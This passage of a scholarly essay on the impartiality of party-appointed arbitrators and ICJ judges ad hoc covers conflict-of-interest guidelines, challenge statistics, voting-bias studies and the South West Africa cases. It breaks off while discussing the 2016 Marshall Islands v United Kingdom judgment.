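Orange-list situations might cause doubt, so the arbitrator must disclose them. One example is having acted as counsel for a party in an unrelated matter within the past three years. If neither party objects within thirty days, the arbitrator can serve. The green list covers situations that need no disclosure, such as having published a general opinion on a legal question that also arises in the case.

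Repeat appointments are on the orange list. An arbitrator must disclose two or more appointments by the same party or its affiliates within three years, or more than three by the same lawyer or law firm. The 2024 edition applies the same thresholds to work helping a party or firm with mock trials or hearing preparation. There is an exception for fields such as shipping and commodities, where parties are well known to appoint the same few specialists by custom. In *Halliburton*, the Supreme Court also considered custom, but found that arbitrations under that type of insurance policy did require disclosure.

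Passing one of these thresholds gives the other side something to consider but does not disqualify anyone. For disclosure, the IBA asks how the facts might look "in the eyes of the parties", while for removal it asks what a reasonable third person would think. This difference encourages arbitrators to disclose facts that would not justify removing them. Slaughter and May point out that English law applies the outside observer's view to disclosure too.

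The lists do not bind tribunals unless the parties adopt them. The London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), which administers commercial cases, treats them as non-binding when it decides challenges, according to CIS Arbitration Forum (2026). They are still useful because an arbitrator can consult them before anyone challenges him.

The IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest are better at revealing an arbitrator's ties than their leanings. Appointments are easy to count, but an arbitrator who has argued in articles for years that states should usually win investment cases may have no tie to the respondent, and the green list does not require disclosure of those articles. The 2024 edition does put publicly advocating a position on the case itself, including on social media, on the orange list. An arbitrator who made remarks like those attributed to Judge Sebutinde would therefore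 at least have to disclose them.

### Limits on working in several roles

The IBA lists mostly require disclosure. UNCITRAL's *Code of Conduct for Arbitrators in International Investment Dispute Resolution* (2024) also prohibits some combinations of work. UNCITRAL adopted the code in July 2023, and the General Assembly recommended it that December.

While sitting in an investment case, an arbitrator may not act as a lawyer or expert witness in any other proceeding that involves the same government measure, the same or a related party, or the same provision of the same treaty or other instrument containing the consent to arbitrate. For example, if three foreign investors bring separate claims over one regulation, an arbitrator sitting in the first case cannot also be counsel in the other two.

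For three years after a case ends, a former arbitrator may not act as lawyer or expert in another investment dispute about the same measure or involving the same or a related party. The period is one year for disputes about the same provision.

The word "same" keeps the ban narrow. UNCITRAL's commentary gives the example of an arbitrator deciding a claim under Article 13 of the Energy Charter Treaty, which covers expropriation. That arbitrator may not act as counsel in another case about Article 13, but may in one that concerns only Article 10, on fair treatment. The parties can also agree to waive any of these limits. The code lets arbitrators sit in any number of related cases, so it would not have stopped Rokison from accepting the second Chubb appointment.

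But an arbitrator would have had to tell the parties about it if the code had applied to the dispute. The code requires arbitrators to disclose all appointments by a party or its lawyers over the past five years, and professional relationships with the parties, their lawyers, their funders, the other arbitrators and the expert witnesses. The five-year period is longer than the IBA's three, and arbitrators must disclose even a single appointment. The code also forbids arbitrators to discuss the substance of the case privately with one side, which is what Slovenia's arbitrator did.

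The UNCITRAL code applies only if a treaty or set of rules incorporates it or the parties agree to it, and any challenge to an arbitrator for breaking it follows the procedure that already governs the case.

### Who rules on the challenge

At ICSID, the unchallenged arbitrators rule on a challenge. The Chairman decides only if they are equally divided, or if the challenge is to a sole arbitrator or a majority of the tribunal. Under the UNCITRAL Rules, the appointing authority decides. The LCIA and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) each have a body, called a court, that rules on challenges in their cases.

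Critics object to the ICSID arrangement, in which the other two arbitrators decide a challenge. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Will Proposed ICSID Arbitration Rule 23 Put an End to Legitimacy Concerns* (2019) points out that investment arbitrators often meet again. An arbitrator who removes a colleague may later face a similar challenge, and so has an interest in setting the bar high. If the two reject the challenge, they also have to keep working with the colleague. But they know the case and, unlike an outside authority, have seen how the arbitrator behaves in private.

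Arbitrators do sometimes uphold a challenge to a colleague. *Caratube v Kazakhstan*, in March 2014, appears to have been the first contested ICSID case in which they did. The challenge was to Bruno Boesch, whom Kazakhstan had also appointed in an earlier case, *Ruby Roz*. Both claims concerned businesses linked to the Hourani family, the facts overlapped, and the same law firm represented Kazakhstan each time.

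The other two arbitrators, Laurent Lévy and Laurent Aynès, thought an outsider would find it very likely that what Boesch had learned in *Ruby Roz* would affect his view of the new case. He also knew of evidence they had not seen, which would leave the tribunal unbalanced. They did not question his honesty, and they did not think the repeat appointment alone was enough to disqualify him.

The same idea came up again in February 2026, when two arbitrators disqualified Philippe Sands in *Buried Hill v Turkmenistan*. Similar facts, legal issues and witnesses often recur in investment disputes, and the law-firm website International Arbitration reports that the two arbitrators did not consider overlap with another case enough by itself to disqualify him. But they concluded that his continued participation would create an imbalance within the tribunal.

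These rulings complicate one defence of party appointment, that a chosen member brings knowledge the others lack. Boesch was disqualified because he had heard evidence about the disputed events in a proceeding where the claimants in *Caratube* had no chance to answer it. A general understanding of Kazakhstan's law would hardly have disqualified him.

Fellow arbitrators also decided Mauritius's challenge to Judge Greenwood, in a case under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Mauritius claims the Chagos islands, which Britain administered, and it objected to a marine reserve that Britain had declared around them in 2010. Britain appointed Greenwood to the five-member tribunal. He had advised and represented the British government for many years before joining the ICJ in February 2009, and in early 2011 he helped the Foreign Office choose its new legal adviser.

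Mauritius wanted the tribunal to ask whether these links created an appearance of bias, as a domestic court or a commercial arbitrator would. The other four arbitrators instead relied on the practice of courts that hear disputes between states, and required Mauritius to prove justifiable grounds for doubting Greenwood's independence and impartiality in this case. They unanimously rejected the challenge in 2011.

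The decision resembles the ICJ's tolerance of judges with diplomatic careers. But Greenwood's work for the government was fairly recent, and the IBA's guidelines would call for disclosure of work for a party in the previous three years. He could have declined to help choose the legal adviser, and advising on a party's senior legal appointment looks bad for someone about to judge that party. Greenwood later joined a unanimous finding that Britain had breached the Convention. He was in the three-to-two majority for the answer Britain wanted on whether the tribunal could decide which state was the "coastal State".

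### An award lost to an undisclosed tie

In *Eiser v Spain*, Spain learned of an arbitrator's conflict of interest only after it had lost. Eiser, an investor in solar power, claimed that Spain had unlawfully withdrawn subsidies. It appointed Stanimir Alexandrov, then a partner in the law firm Sidley Austin, as an arbitrator and hired the Brattle Group, a consultancy, to calculate its losses. In May 2017 the tribunal unanimously awarded Eiser €128 million.

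Alexandrov had worked with Brattle as counsel in several other cases, some of them at the same time as Eiser's, and with the same Brattle expert. He had not disclosed this. Spain said it found out only after the award, and asked an ICSID annulment committee of three new members to set the award aside.

The committee annulled the whole award in June 2020. It decided that an outside observer would see an obvious appearance of bias, since Alexandrov was assessing an expert he relied on in his own practice. He should have disclosed the relationship so that Spain could decide whether to challenge him. The tribunal had therefore not been properly constituted, and Spain had lost the protection of a basic rule of procedure.

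The other two arbitrators, including Spain's appointee, agreed with every part of the award. The committee did not think this cured the problem, because Alexandrov's views might have influenced theirs in deliberation. Nobody could show that they had, but Spain needed to establish only that the award might have been different.

The result was harsher than in *Halliburton*. Rokison had time to explain himself and offer a remedy before the court ruled, while Alexandrov's silence came to light only after the case was over, when Spain could no longer ask for a different arbitrator. Eiser lost three years and its award because of a relationship between two people it had brought into the case, which its lawyers might have spotted.

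The guidelines of the time did not clearly cover the tie between Alexandrov and Brattle. The IBA's 2024 orange list includes the situation where an arbitrator, as counsel in another matter, is instructing an expert who appears in the arbitration. UNCITRAL's code covers professional relationships with experts over the previous five years, so it would also cover collaborations that had ended within that period.

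### Why so few challenges succeed

As of May 2026, ICSID's *Decisions on Disqualification* listed 128 rulings since 1982, eight of which upheld the challenge. ICSID made eight of the 128 rulings in 2025, rejecting the challenge each time. Such rulings are also uncommon, given that ICSID had registered 1,085 cases by the end of 2025.

The ICC received 38 challenges in 29 cases in 2025 and accepted two, according to its *Dispute Resolution 2025 Statistics* (2026). CIS Arbitration Forum gives similar figures for the LCIA. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *New Book* (2015) gives older and rather different figures for the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), whose Secretary-General often rules on challenges under the UNCITRAL Rules.

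| Institution | Period | Number counted | Upheld | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICSID | 1982 to May 2026 | 128 rulings | 8 (6%) | The other arbitrators, or the Chairman |
| ICC | 2025 | 38 challenges | 2 (5%) | ICC Court |
| LCIA | 2017 to 2022 | 39 challenges | 2 (5%) | LCIA Court |
| PCA Secretary-General | 1976 to about 2014 | 28 challenges | 7 (25%) | Secretary-General |

Challenges may rarely succeed because the rules are too weak or the wrong people apply them. Moses, in *Challenging an Arbitrator*, puts the ICSID success rate at about 5 per cent and attributes it largely to the other two arbitrators usually deciding the challenge. The PCA's higher figure fits her view. The ICC and LCIA figures do not, because outside bodies decide challenges there and uphold them about as rarely as ICSID does. However, the ICC can refuse to confirm an arbitrator when a party objects before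 the appointment takes effect, so some of the strongest objections never appear among its challenges.

Parties also file challenges they expect to lose. An ICSID challenge suspends the case unless the parties agree to continue. Under the current timetable, a challenge can take about two months even if everyone meets the deadlines. The challenge in Paulsson's Costa Rica case took nine months. A respondent that expects to owe money may welcome the delay, or hope the arbitrator will resign to avoid a quarrel.

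The ICSID list offers some support for this suspicion. *ConocoPhillips v Venezuela* accounts for eight rulings and another claim against Venezuela for four, all of them rejections. Venezuela was the respondent in 32 of the 128 rulings, or a quarter. These figures do not prove that it abused the procedure, because it has faced many claims and investors brought some of the challenges, as in *Blue Bank*. But we would expect a low success rate if some parties kept bringing challenges.

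Fear of failure, however, discourages challenges, because a party whose challenge fails has to go on arguing before someone it has accused of bias. *Time after Time*, a study of challenges in four forums, calls the decision to bring one among the most sensitive that counsel can make. Cautious lawyers will drop weak complaints and perhaps some good ones.

Resignations make the most difference to how often challenges remove an arbitrator. *New Book* reports that parties had brought 84 challenges at ICSID by mid-2014. Only four succeeded, but 21 arbitrators resigned, so about 30 per cent of the challenges ended with the arbitrator leaving. At the PCA, seven challenges succeeded and three arbitrators resigned, which gives 36 per cent. The two institutions' rates are much closer when resignations are included than when only successful challenges are counted.

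A resignation does not show that the challenge was sound. Torres Bernárdez resigned before anyone had ruled on the challenge against him, and an arbitrator who has done nothing wrong may resign to save the parties time. But an arbitrator who expects to lose also has good reason to resign before a ruling goes on record. If the strongest challenges tend to end in resignation, the ones that reach a decision are weaker than average, and most will fail even under a test that is strict on arbitrators.

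The ICC's figures leave the same uncertainty. The ICC replaced 35 arbitrators who resigned in 2025, but it does not report how many left because of an objection rather than illness or another job. It also reports that 41 per cent of new arbitrators made a disclosure before taking their seats, up from 31 per cent in 2020. Under its 2026 rules, arbitrators must disclose when in doubt, so the share may rise again. More disclosure could lead to more objections before appointment and fewer challenges afterwards, without much change in the proportion of challenges that succeed.

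ICSID upheld no challenges between March 2014 and December 2022, but it has upheld three of eighteen since the start of 2023. With so few cases, one or two unusual appointments could explain the change.

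## Whether members favour the side that chose them

A challenge concerns one arbitrator's ties and conduct. Voting records allow a broader test, because researchers can compare the members a party chose with colleagues who heard the same arguments. Abolitionists expect chosen members to vote for the side that chose them. If judges ad hoc instead behave as Elihu Lauterpacht described, we would expect a fair number to vote against the state that appointed them, but few at the ICJ do.

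### Voting for one's own state

*Voting Behavior of National Judges in International Courts* (Suh, 1969) examined the decisions of the ICJ and its predecessor from 1922 to August 1967. Judges whom a party had appointed, or who shared its nationality, cast 203 votes, about 82 per cent of them in that party's favour. *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* (Ma and Guo, 2017) reports that judges ad hoc supported the state that chose them in 108 of 119 votes (91 per cent), while elected judges supported their own country about 70 per cent of the time.

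Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, extended the count to 2004. Their 2004 draft, *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?*, gives the votes in the 56 disputes between states in which the ICJ had voted on substantive questions since 1946. For each ruling, they recorded whether a judge had voted for the applicant (the state that brought the case) or the respondent.

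Researchers asked whether a judge from one state is more likely to vote for that state than a judge from another state is. If only legal reasons influenced the votes, there should be no difference. This comparison let them avoid judging whether each vote was correct, which would have required deciding who deserved to win, and that is rarely obvious.

Ma and Guo applied much the same method to the years 2005 to 2016. The Court decided 32 cases in that period but voted on substantive issues in only 18. Nearly all the judges with a tie to a party were judges ad hoc, so their study adds little evidence about national judges.

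| Study | Period | Judges ad hoc voting for the state that chose them | National judges voting for their own state | Other judges voting for the same parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh | 1922 to 1967 | 108 of 119 (91%) | about 70% | not available |
| Posner and de Figueiredo | 1946 to 2004 | 94 of 104 (90%) | 49 of 56 (88%) | about 50% |
| Ma and Guo | 2005 to 2016 | 29 of 33 (88%) | 2 of 2 | about 50% |

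The 2004 draft gives a slightly lower rate for other judges, 47 to 48 per cent, but its totals show that this group includes the judge tied to the opposing side. Without those judges, 51 per cent of the 1,277 votes favoured applicants and 49 per cent favoured respondents.

The three studies have very similar results for judges ad hoc, whose support for the appointing state has hardly changed in almost a century, but different results for national judges. Suh's gap of about twenty points between the two groups suggests that election by an international body and years of work with the same colleagues make a judge more independent. In the later study the gap is under three points, which is too small to mean much with only 56 votes by national judges.

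The two studies cover different courts and count votes differently. Suh included the Permanent Court and praised two of its elected judges, Robert Finlay of Britain and Dionisio Anzilotti of Italy, for their sense of responsibility. Judges like them may have lowered his figure for national judges.

### Bias or honest agreement

A judge may vote for his own state because it is right. The two national judges in Ma and Guo's sample both supported their own countries, and the count does not distinguish between their votes. Bruno Simma joined the majority that found for Germany against Italy in 2012, whereas Hisashi Owada of Japan was one of four dissenters when Australia won its case against Japanese whaling in 2014.

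Still, good legal arguments can't explain a rate of 90 per cent on both sides. Suppose each party has a judge on the bench, and each judge supports his own side in nine cases out of ten. Both judges then support their own sides in at least eight cases out of ten. Only one side can win, so in each of those cases one of the two must have voted against the result.

Posner and de Figueiredo also compared each judge's votes in cases involving the judge's home state with that judge's votes in other cases. This rules out a general tendency to favour applicants or respondents as the explanation. A judge was still about 90 per cent likely to vote for the home state. The comparison left out anyone who had voted only once, which removed many judges ad hoc, so it mainly shows that elected judges favour their own countries too.

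None of this proves bad faith, since judges may find their own country's view of a dispute the most natural one after long careers in government service. Suh didn't think his figures showed that a system with national judges must conflict with international justice. He cited Arnold McNair, the British judge, who voted fifteen times in cases involving Britain. In four of those votes McNair dissented from a majority that had ruled against Britain, and he was still widely regarded as independent.

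Suh was more critical of judges ad hoc. José Joaquín Caicedo Castilla, whom Colombia appointed in its dispute with Peru over a political refugee, cast eight votes and dissented in five of them, twice without writing an opinion to explain why. Suh thought Caicedo Castilla's opinions relied heavily on political arguments, such as the claim that Colombia was defending the general interest of Latin America. He thought all but a few other judges ad hoc had behaved in much the same way.

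A judge's reasons are therefore better evidence of partiality than a vote, but they are much harder to count. Researchers also have to simplify the votes, because a judgment often decides several questions. Posner and de Figueiredo classified each judgment as an overall win or loss, and admitted that two of France's formal victories looked more like defeats in practice.

States may also settle disputes with obvious answers and bring only the difficult ones to judgment. Unclear law gives judges more room to follow their sympathies, so they may look more partisan in these cases than they would across all disputes. Posner and de Figueiredo thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

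The draft also suggests that judges try to hide their bias. A respondent can win a whole case on a single point, such as a lack of jurisdiction, so a judge who wants to help it can support it on that point and vote against it on everything else. Judges from respondent states favoured their own state in 85 per cent of cases and on 80 per cent of separate issues. Judges from other countries showed a similar gap, favouring the respondent in 46 per cent of cases and on 43 per cent of issues. The two gaps differ by two percentage points, which is weak evidence that judges were hiding bias.

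### Votes against the appointing state

In four of the 33 instances Ma and Guo counted, a judge ad hoc voted against the state that appointed him. Gilbert Guillaume, whom France appointed when Djibouti sued it, agreed in 2008 that France had breached a treaty on mutual legal assistance. Yves Daudet, a Frenchman whom Burkina Faso appointed in a frontier dispute with Niger, voted in 2013 to reject Burkina Faso's main claims.

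All four votes came in unanimous rulings. Whenever the Court divided on the main claims, every judge ad hoc in the sample supported the appointing state. We would expect this pattern if judges follow the law where it is clear and give the appointing state the benefit of any doubt. Judge Greenwood's votes in the Chagos arbitration also fit this pattern.

Aharon Barak's votes in the Gaza case do not fit this pattern so easily. Israel appointed him, but he voted for two of the six measures that the Court ordered against it in January 2024. He was readier to rule against Israel than Julia Sebutinde, a judge elected by the United Nations, who opposed all six.

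Barak's votes would hardly change the statistics, because Ma and Guo counted only final judgments and the January order dealt with urgent measures. A researcher who gave him a single score for the order would probably count him as voting for Israel, because he opposed the other four measures. A rate of 90 per cent can therefore include judges who rejected a good part of what the appointing state wanted.

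We also can't infer a judge's motives from such votes. Posner and de Figueiredo point out that a judge might vote against his own state from conviction, or do so occasionally to appear impartial. In Barak's case, conviction seems at least as likely, given what he had written about his own beliefs.

### Judges with no party of their own

Some of this agreement may come more from a shared outlook than from being chosen. Judges whose states are not parties offer a way to check this, because neither litigant chose them. If they also vote for states that resemble their own, a judge ad hoc might have supported the same state even if it had not appointed them.

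In their 2005 article, Posner and de Figueiredo found strong evidence that judges favour states about as wealthy as their own. The evidence that judges favour states with a similar political system was weaker, and the evidence on language and religion weaker still. They found little or no sign that regional or military ties influenced the votes. In the draft, they had called the evidence on political systems strong, so they evidently became more cautious before publication.

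The raw numbers in the draft are more striking, but they appear to include the parties' own judges, which would exaggerate NATO's influence. Judges from NATO countries voted for the applicant 57 per cent of the time when only the applicant belonged to NATO, and 31 per cent when only the respondent did. An American judge who voted for the United States would count in these figures as showing NATO solidarity.

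Two other studies found less evidence of favouritism. Edith Brown Weiss, whose 1987 work the draft quotes, saw no significant regional, political or economic alignments among the judges, although the Soviet and Syrian judges always voted together. Ma and Guo found that neither wealth nor democracy predicted votes between 2005 and 2016. Judges supported respondents that shared their own state's main language in 11 of 14 votes, which is too small a sample to show much, and they showed no such preference for applicants.

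Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, measured political sympathy more directly. He used a statistical model of the ICJ's non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to place the judges along a line, with those who often agreed close together. He then compared their positions with those of their home states, which earlier researchers had worked out from United Nations General Assembly votes.

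The main division on the Court was the same as in the General Assembly, between states that side with Western countries and states that oppose them. Judges were more likely to disagree with each other if their governments did. Judges from more pro-Western states were less likely to support anti-Western litigants.

Dyevre's result need not contradict Ma and Guo's. Ma and Guo included unanimous rulings, in which political differences cannot appear because every judge votes the same way. Dyevre left those rulings out, so he can show how judges divide once they disagree but not how often politics matters across the Court's work. Wealth is also a rather crude proxy for foreign policy, since two equally rich states can be bitter opponents.

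His findings do not show that governments instruct their judges, since a judge and a diplomat from the same country may have studied at the same university and reached similar views about intervention or sovereignty. His findings also do not explain away the votes of judges ad hoc. In the 2004 draft, a judge's tie to a party remained by far the strongest influence after the authors allowed for wealth, political system, region and NATO membership.

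### Counting dissents in arbitration

There are fewer votes to count in arbitration, because most tribunals issue a single award, which is often confidential. Researchers have therefore looked at separate opinions in investment cases. The arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg found in 2010 that when party-appointed arbitrators dissented, they favoured the party that appointed them nearly 100 per cent of the time. He concluded that such dissents cast doubt on the arbitrators' neutrality.

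Sergio Puig, a law professor, made a similar count. Party-appointed arbitrators wrote 94 per cent of the opinions he classified as dissents. About 65 per cent of the opinions favoured the party that appointed the writer. He could not say whom the others favoured, but he found no case of an appointee dissenting against the appointing party.

Rogers objects first that both researchers treated every separate opinion as a dissent. Lawyers normally use that word only for an opinion that rejects the result. An arbitrator who agrees with the award and adds a comment, as Egypt's appointee did in *Wena Hotels*, has written a concurring opinion. Puig himself noted that some of the opinions made only procedural points or neutral points of law. Rogers thinks such an opinion may even hurt the appointing party, because it makes the award harder to attack.

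She is right about the classification, so van den Berg's figure of nearly 100 per cent may be too high. But her objection mostly removes opinions from the count. Puig listed 19 of 54 opinions as unclear, and the other 35 all favoured the appointing party. If arbitrators dissented without regard to who had appointed them, that would be as unlikely as tossing 35 heads in a row.

Rogers also objects that separate opinions are uncommon, appearing in 22 per cent of van den Berg's cases and about 16 per cent of Puig's. If party-appointed arbitrators were as partisan as critics fear, she argues, the losing side's appointee would dissent in every case. In roughly four cases out of five, that appointee signed the award instead.

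This stronger argument suggests a real difference from the ICJ, where judges ad hoc support the appointing state about nine times in ten. But the two figures measure different things, because an arbitrator who signs the award may already have bargained down the damages. Van den Berg also replied that a 22 per cent dissent rate compares badly with about 8 per cent in commercial arbitration.

Arbitrators may also avoid dissent for career reasons. Anton Strezhnev, a political scientist, found that arbitrators who dissented later received fewer appointments as presiding arbitrator. Rogers points out that Strezhnev found no such link with later appointments by parties. On this evidence, dissenting carries no obvious career penalty for arbitrators who rely on party appointments. That gives only partial support to the common defence of party appointment that the market punishes partisans.

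Van den Berg would accept dissents only if something went fundamentally wrong in the procedure or someone threatened the arbitrator with physical harm. He thinks an arbitrator who sincerely believes the majority has made a fundamental mistake of law should stay silent. His numbers don't support that rule, because an honest arbitrator whose legal views attracted the appointing party would also tend to dissent in its favour.

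### Two reasons a member might lean

The selection effect and the affiliation effect can lead to the same vote. An investor, for example, may appoint a lawyer who has long read investment treaties broadly. His vote reflects only selection if he would have reached the same conclusions as an institution's appointee. It also reflects affiliation if he would have been somewhat more sympathetic to the state had the state appointed him.

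An appointment could change an arbitrator's judgment because he feels grateful, hopes for more work, or starts to see the dispute from the side that trusted him. The pressure was open in one investment case, when Canadian investors, the Loewen group, sued the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) over a $500 million court judgment in Mississippi.

The arbitrator whom the United States appointed, a former federal judge, later described meeting government officials before he accepted. According to Rogers, they told him, "if we lose this case we could lose NAFTA". He admitted feeling the pressure. The United States won, but that does not prove the conversation affected the award.

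Voting records don't separate the two effects. When an arbitrator votes for the side that appointed him, nobody can observe how he would have voted if the other side, or no side, had appointed him. To address this, Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, used an experiment that randomised the appointments.

Researchers sent international arbitrators a short description of an imaginary dispute. They told some that one of the parties had appointed them, and did not tell others who had. A summary by FedArb, an arbitration provider, mentions another group who were told that the parties had appointed them jointly. All the arbitrators then said how the parties should share the costs of the arbitration.

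The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so the groups should have held much the same opinions on average. No party had looked through the participants' publications or interviewed them. Any systematic difference between the groups' answers must therefore come from what they had been told about the appointment, so it measures the affiliation effect alone.

Puig reported in a post for Wolters Kluwer that, among the 266 participants, arbitrators appointed by one party were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party bear costs.

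The passage that FedArb quotes from the working paper compares arbitrators appointed by opposing sides. If the 20 points measure the gap between those two groups, appointment shifts an arbitrator perhaps 10 points from neutral. FedArb's post, however, compares party appointment with blind appointment, which would make the shift the full 20 points. Either way, being told which side had appointed them was enough to change experienced professionals' answers, even though the case was imaginary and they had no client or fee at stake.

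### How far the experiment reaches

The participants decided only about costs. Arbitrators usually have wide discretion over costs, whereas a ruling on liability must follow from a treaty and the evidence. *The David Effect and ISDS* (2017), by the same researchers, shows how easily other facts can influence a decision about costs. Both papers use data from one set of experiments, according to their replication data (2017).

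In that paper, which reports 257 responses, Puig and Strezhnev varied how wealthy the investor's home country and the state being sued were. When the state won, arbitrators were more likely to order the investor to pay the state's legal costs if the state was poor. Puig and Strezhnev suggest that arbitrators dislike unequal resources but want to help only a party that deserves it. If a state's poverty can change a costs order, the effect of an arbitrator's appointment on costs may be a poor guide to its effect on the main decision.

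The participants also answered alone, and Puig acknowledges that the experiment cannot show how individual bias affects a tribunal's collective decision. Real arbitrators have to persuade two colleagues and give written reasons, which might restrain a bias toward the party that appointed them. But they also spend months in contact with that party's arguments and may hope for another appointment, which might strengthen the bias. The effect in real cases could therefore be smaller or larger than in the survey.

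The experiment cannot measure the size of the selection effect because its design removes that effect. To measure it, a researcher would need arbitrators whom parties had chosen in the usual way but who did not know which party had chosen them. Blind appointment would produce such arbitrators, but the American scheme that offers it had no reported cases as of 2017.

At the ICJ, a state chooses a judge ad hoc for a known dispute, while a national judge already holds a seat when the dispute arises. If being chosen for the case made a big difference, judges ad hoc should support their side much more often than national judges do. Suh's figures show such a gap, but the later figures show hardly any. The comparison is rough, because a government normally has a large part in getting its national elected and may prefer someone likely to support it.

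Comparing judges ad hoc who are nationals of the appointing state with those who are not would help separate the effect of appointment from that of national allegiance. Posner and de Figueiredo treated both kinds alike, and a single contrary vote by a Frenchman whom Burkina Faso appointed is too little evidence to replace that comparison.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Blind appointment is the natural remedy for the affiliation effect. Puig writes at one point in the post that blinding can directly address only the selection effect. This looks like a slip, because Puig later recommends blinding against the affiliation effect, which is also the effect the experiment measured.

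A tribunal's rules can reduce the selection effect only by limiting each party's choice, for example by having an institution appoint members or by appointing them in rotation. Paulsson's compromise, in which the parties choose from a list of qualified people, would help less because each side would still pick the most sympathetic person on the list.

Disclosure helps with some causes of both effects. A record of repeat appointments shows the other side that an arbitrator may hope for more work, and may also suggest that a party has found someone whose opinions it likes. Disclosure does little about bias that comes only from an arbitrator's convictions.

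The choice of remedy also depends on which effect one objects to. Rogers values a chosen arbitrator's existing convictions as a protection against groupthink, so she has reason to accept the selection effect. Her argument gives no such reason to accept the affiliation effect, because an arbitrator who changes his view after learning who appointed him does not bring a different outlook to the tribunal. Someone who accepts her defence could therefore support blinding. Abolitionists object to both effects, so blinding would meet only part of their complaint.

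Blinding would do little about an elected national judge at the ICJ, because he knows which country is his own. Neutral appointment would also do little, because the party did not choose him for the case. If his leaning comes from allegiance, as the committee of 1927 supposed, the only complete remedy is for him to step aside. Blinding could at most help with foreign judges ad hoc, and only if the Court stopped telling each state whom the other had chosen.

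## Whether a partial member changes the result

Judges ad hoc support the state that chose them about nine times in ten, but a single vote may have little effect on a large bench. Joan Donoghue told the International Law Commission that even a slavish vote had very limited value among sixteen or seventeen. Defenders of party appointment add that partisans cancel each other out when both sides have one.

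### One loyal vote among neutral ones

When a tribunal of three decides by majority and each side has appointed a member who always votes for it, those two votes offset each other and the presiding arbitrator decides the case. If only one side has such a member, and the other two are neutral and vote independently, each equally likely to vote either way, that side loses only when both neutrals vote against it. That happens a quarter of the time, so the side wins 75 per cent of its cases.

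On a bench of fifteen with one member loyal to one side and fourteen neutrals who are each equally likely to vote either way, that side needs seven of the neutral votes and wins about 60 per cent of the time. The loyal vote decides the result only when the neutrals split evenly, and in half of those cases a neutral in the same seat would have voted the same way. Replacing a neutral with a loyal member therefore raises the side's chance of winning by half the chance of an even split. On a bench of three, the two neutrals split evenly half the time, so the gain is 25 percentage points. The gain falls to just over ten points on the bench of fifteen, where the neutrals split seven to seven about 21 per cent of the time.

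These figures assume that the member always supports his side and that the law is evenly balanced. If he supports his side nine times in ten, they fall to 70 and 58 per cent. In the right-hand half of the table, each neutral instead has only a one-in-five chance of siding with the party.

| Members | Even odds, no loyal member | Even odds, one loyal member | Weak case, no loyal member | Weak case, one loyal member |
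|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 10% | 36% |
| 5 | 50% | 69% | 6% | 18% |
| 15 | 50% | 60% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

A member loyal to the party that appointed them can therefore win that party many weak cases on a tribunal of three arbitrators, but hardly any on a bench of fifteen judges.

The model also treats the neutrals' votes as independent, so it may overstate or understate how often the loyal vote decides a case. That vote would never matter if all fourteen neutrals thought alike, and it would decide every case if they formed two fixed camps of seven. Dyevre found that when ICJ judges disagree, they divide much as their governments do in the General Assembly, so camps of some kind are a real possibility.

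Even when two partisans cancel each other out, the tribunal is less accurate than one with three neutral members. Suppose each neutral reaches the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Three neutrals voting independently will be right about 78 per cent of the time, but a presiding arbitrator between two partisans will still be right only 70 per cent of the time, unless their arguments improve his judgment, as Rogers hopes. The parties to an arbitration may therefore pay three people for one person's decision. The ICJ hardly has this problem, because on a bench of fifteen, replacing two neutrals with two opposed partisans lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point.

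### South West Africa, 1962 and 1966

In November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia accused South Africa of breaching the League of Nations mandate under which it governed South West Africa, partly by practising apartheid there. The International Court of Justice's *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)* records that the Court found the two applicants were in the same interest, so they shared one judge ad hoc. According to *International Court of Justice*, a note on the 1962 hearings, they chose Louis Mbanefo, chief justice of the high court in Nigeria's Eastern Region. South Africa chose Jacques Theodore van Wyk, one of its own appeal judges.

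The Court first had to decide whether it could hear the case, and in December 1962 it held by eight votes to seven that it could. *South West Africa* (Higgins, 1966), a pair of studies from the International Commission of Jurists, lists the votes by name, with Mbanefo in the majority and van Wyk in the minority. If only South Africa had had a judge ad hoc, the vote would have been seven to seven. The President has a casting vote in a tie, and President Winiarski had voted against jurisdiction, so without Mbanefo the case would probably have been dismissed at that stage.

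In July 1966 the judges divided seven to seven. The new President, Percy Spender, used his casting vote to hold that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in the subject of their claim, so the Court never ruled on apartheid. Mbanefo and van Wyk were again on opposite sides. Without them the vote would have been six to six, and Spender would still have had the casting vote.

The absent judges affected the result more than the two judges the parties had chosen. Six of the seven who dismissed the case had also voted against jurisdiction in 1962, according to a newspaper analysis from the time, *The World Court The Implications of the S.-West Africa Judgment*. Of the eight who had voted for jurisdiction, only four were still sitting. Venzke explains in *Public Interests in the International Court of Justice* that the Court had held regular elections in 1963, Judge Badawi had died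 in 1965 and Judge Bustamante was ill. Badawi's successor followed the usual practice of not joining a case already under way. Badawi and Bustamante had both been in the 1962 majority, and a vote for the applicants from either would have given them a majority in 1966.

Judge Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan was also absent. Spender had pressed him to step aside, and Venzke writes that the British judge Gerald Fitzmaurice, who had written a joint dissent with Spender in 1962, helped persuade him. Zafrulla Khan did not formally recuse himself, and the Court made no decision on the matter.

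Nobody can say for certain how Zafrulla Khan would have voted. If he had supported the applicants, they would have won by eight votes to seven, and if he had supported South Africa, it would have won without a casting vote. Fifteen voting judges could not have tied, so Spender helped to create the tie that he then broke. The Court did not replace Zafrulla Khan for the case or give the applicants a compensating seat. Removing a judge who might favour one side can matter as much as adding one who favours the other, and in 1966 a judge was removed without a ruling that anyone could examine.

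Venzke also observes that all seven judges in the 1966 majority were white. The American and Soviet judges voted with the minority, so the division was not simply racial, but the fourteen votes do not look like independent coin tosses.

### Marshall Islands v United Kingdom, 2016

In October 2016, a sixteen-member bench that included Donoghue split eight to eight in the Marshall Islands' case against Britain over nuclear disarmament. The judges were divided on Britain's first objection, that no dispute existed between the two countries when the case began.

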